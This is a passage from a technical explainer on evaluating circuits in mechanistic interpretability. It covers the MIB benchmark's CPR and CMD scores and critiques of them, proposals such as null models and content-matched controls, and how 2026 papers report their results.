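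In case studies, researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit expected from adding 9 to itself. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2. These experiments hold the attention patterns at their original values, so they cannot detect interactions that occur through changes in attention. Suppressing two groups together, with attention free to change, would test for them.

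### How a benchmark scores circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding circuits instead of individual circuits. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, a synthetic multiple-choice task and the science questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and the benchmark computes f for each one. Two scores summarise the results:

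- **CPR**, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **CMD**, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including its mistakes. The two metrics differ greatly on IOI. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' data, leaving out only the negative name mover L10H7 raises f to 1.34, which improves the CPR score but worsens the CMD score.

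The two scores depend mostly on large circuits. Mueller and colleagues approximate each area with the trapezoidal rule. If they apply it to the proportions of edges themselves, as their formula implies, the circuit with half the edges gets 40% of the weight, and the four circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer get 1.4% together. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, roughly the size of the IOI circuits that automated methods often return.

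Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn masks performed best. The more recent *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, an attribution method that treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as constants during the backward pass. Averaged over three random seeds, RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. This shows that scores that ignore some nonlinearities can still select good circuits, but it doesn't show that the interactions are small. A redundant pair lowers f only at the sizes where both members are missing, and averaging over sizes hides the drop.

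*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for a different reason. A method that correctly gives harmful components large scores will include them in its small circuits, which lowers f and worsens CMD, even though CMD was meant to reward finding such components. The objection is strongest when a circuit includes a harmful component before the helpful ones that offset it.

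The benchmark also includes a model trained to carry out the IOI task with a known circuit, so researchers can check directly which edges a method finds. This avoids the problems with f, but a model built around one known circuit may have fewer backups than GPT-2.

### Proposals for better reporting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare their question, then report the remaining error and the uncertainty, and list all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. They should also run the same analysis on computational null models, such as copies of the network with random weights, to see how often it finds an explanation where there is nothing to explain. If T is the measure of fit and the researcher analyses B null models, the p-value is

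p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high as the real model's) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null models are enough to get below 0.05.

Yavuz proposes three additions for experiments on groups of neurons. The first is a content-matched control, which replaces the neurons' values with those from other prompts of the same kind. In the capital-city experiment, the selected neurons passed the random-neuron control but failed this one. The second is the size distribution of the subsets that are enough to change the answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest such subset had 4 of the 12 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. The third is the clean margin, which is the intact model's lead for the right answer. When this lead is small, almost any subset looks sufficient.

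A researcher can also report noising and denoising effects side by side. The table compares the extra work that each proposal takes.

| Addition | Extra work | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Declared estimand and clean margin | None | Which effects the reported number includes |
| Bootstrap over prompts | No model runs, if the per-prompt results are saved | Uncertainty from the choice of prompts |
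| Ablating the circuit as well as its complement | One mask | Interaction between the circuit and the rest |
| Content-matched control | One mask per set of replacement values | Whether the effect depends on the prompt's content |
| Denoising as well as noising | One run per component and prompt pair | Each component's interaction with the rest |
| All subsets of a 12-component group | 4,096 masks | Every interaction inside the group |
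| 20 null models | 20 repeats of the analysis | How often the method finds something in a null model |

The first five take little compute. At 1.7 seconds per mask, testing all subsets of 12 components takes about two hours. An 18-neuron group like Goodfire's has 262,144 subsets, which would take five days. Testing 100 random subsets of each size would need only about 1,500 masks and would show roughly how many neurons are enough.

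*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes null models as needing little compute because creating one often takes no more than a forward pass. But the researcher also has to repeat the analysis on each one. Ablating every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes up to 4.9 hours, so repeating this on 20 null models would take up to about four days on one GPU.

### Practice in 2026

Papers from 2026 vary in how closely they follow these proposals. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report noising and denoising effects for every head, with confidence intervals from 1,000 prompt pairs. Yavuz publishes the code and saved results, gives bootstrap intervals, and lists every change made to a definition after seeing the data. However, Yavuz uses only one random group of neurons per question. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeat their search for alternative circuits, which shows how much the results vary, but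 do not report a control with random weights.

Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims in mechanistic interpretability, and note recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

Null models may be the hardest proposal to apply to circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates them on probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The same test is awkward for circuit faithfulness because a network with random weights can't do the IOI task, so the numerator and denominator of f are both close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise. A partly trained copy of the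 model that can do some of the task would give a more stable ratio, but it might also contain part of the circuit.
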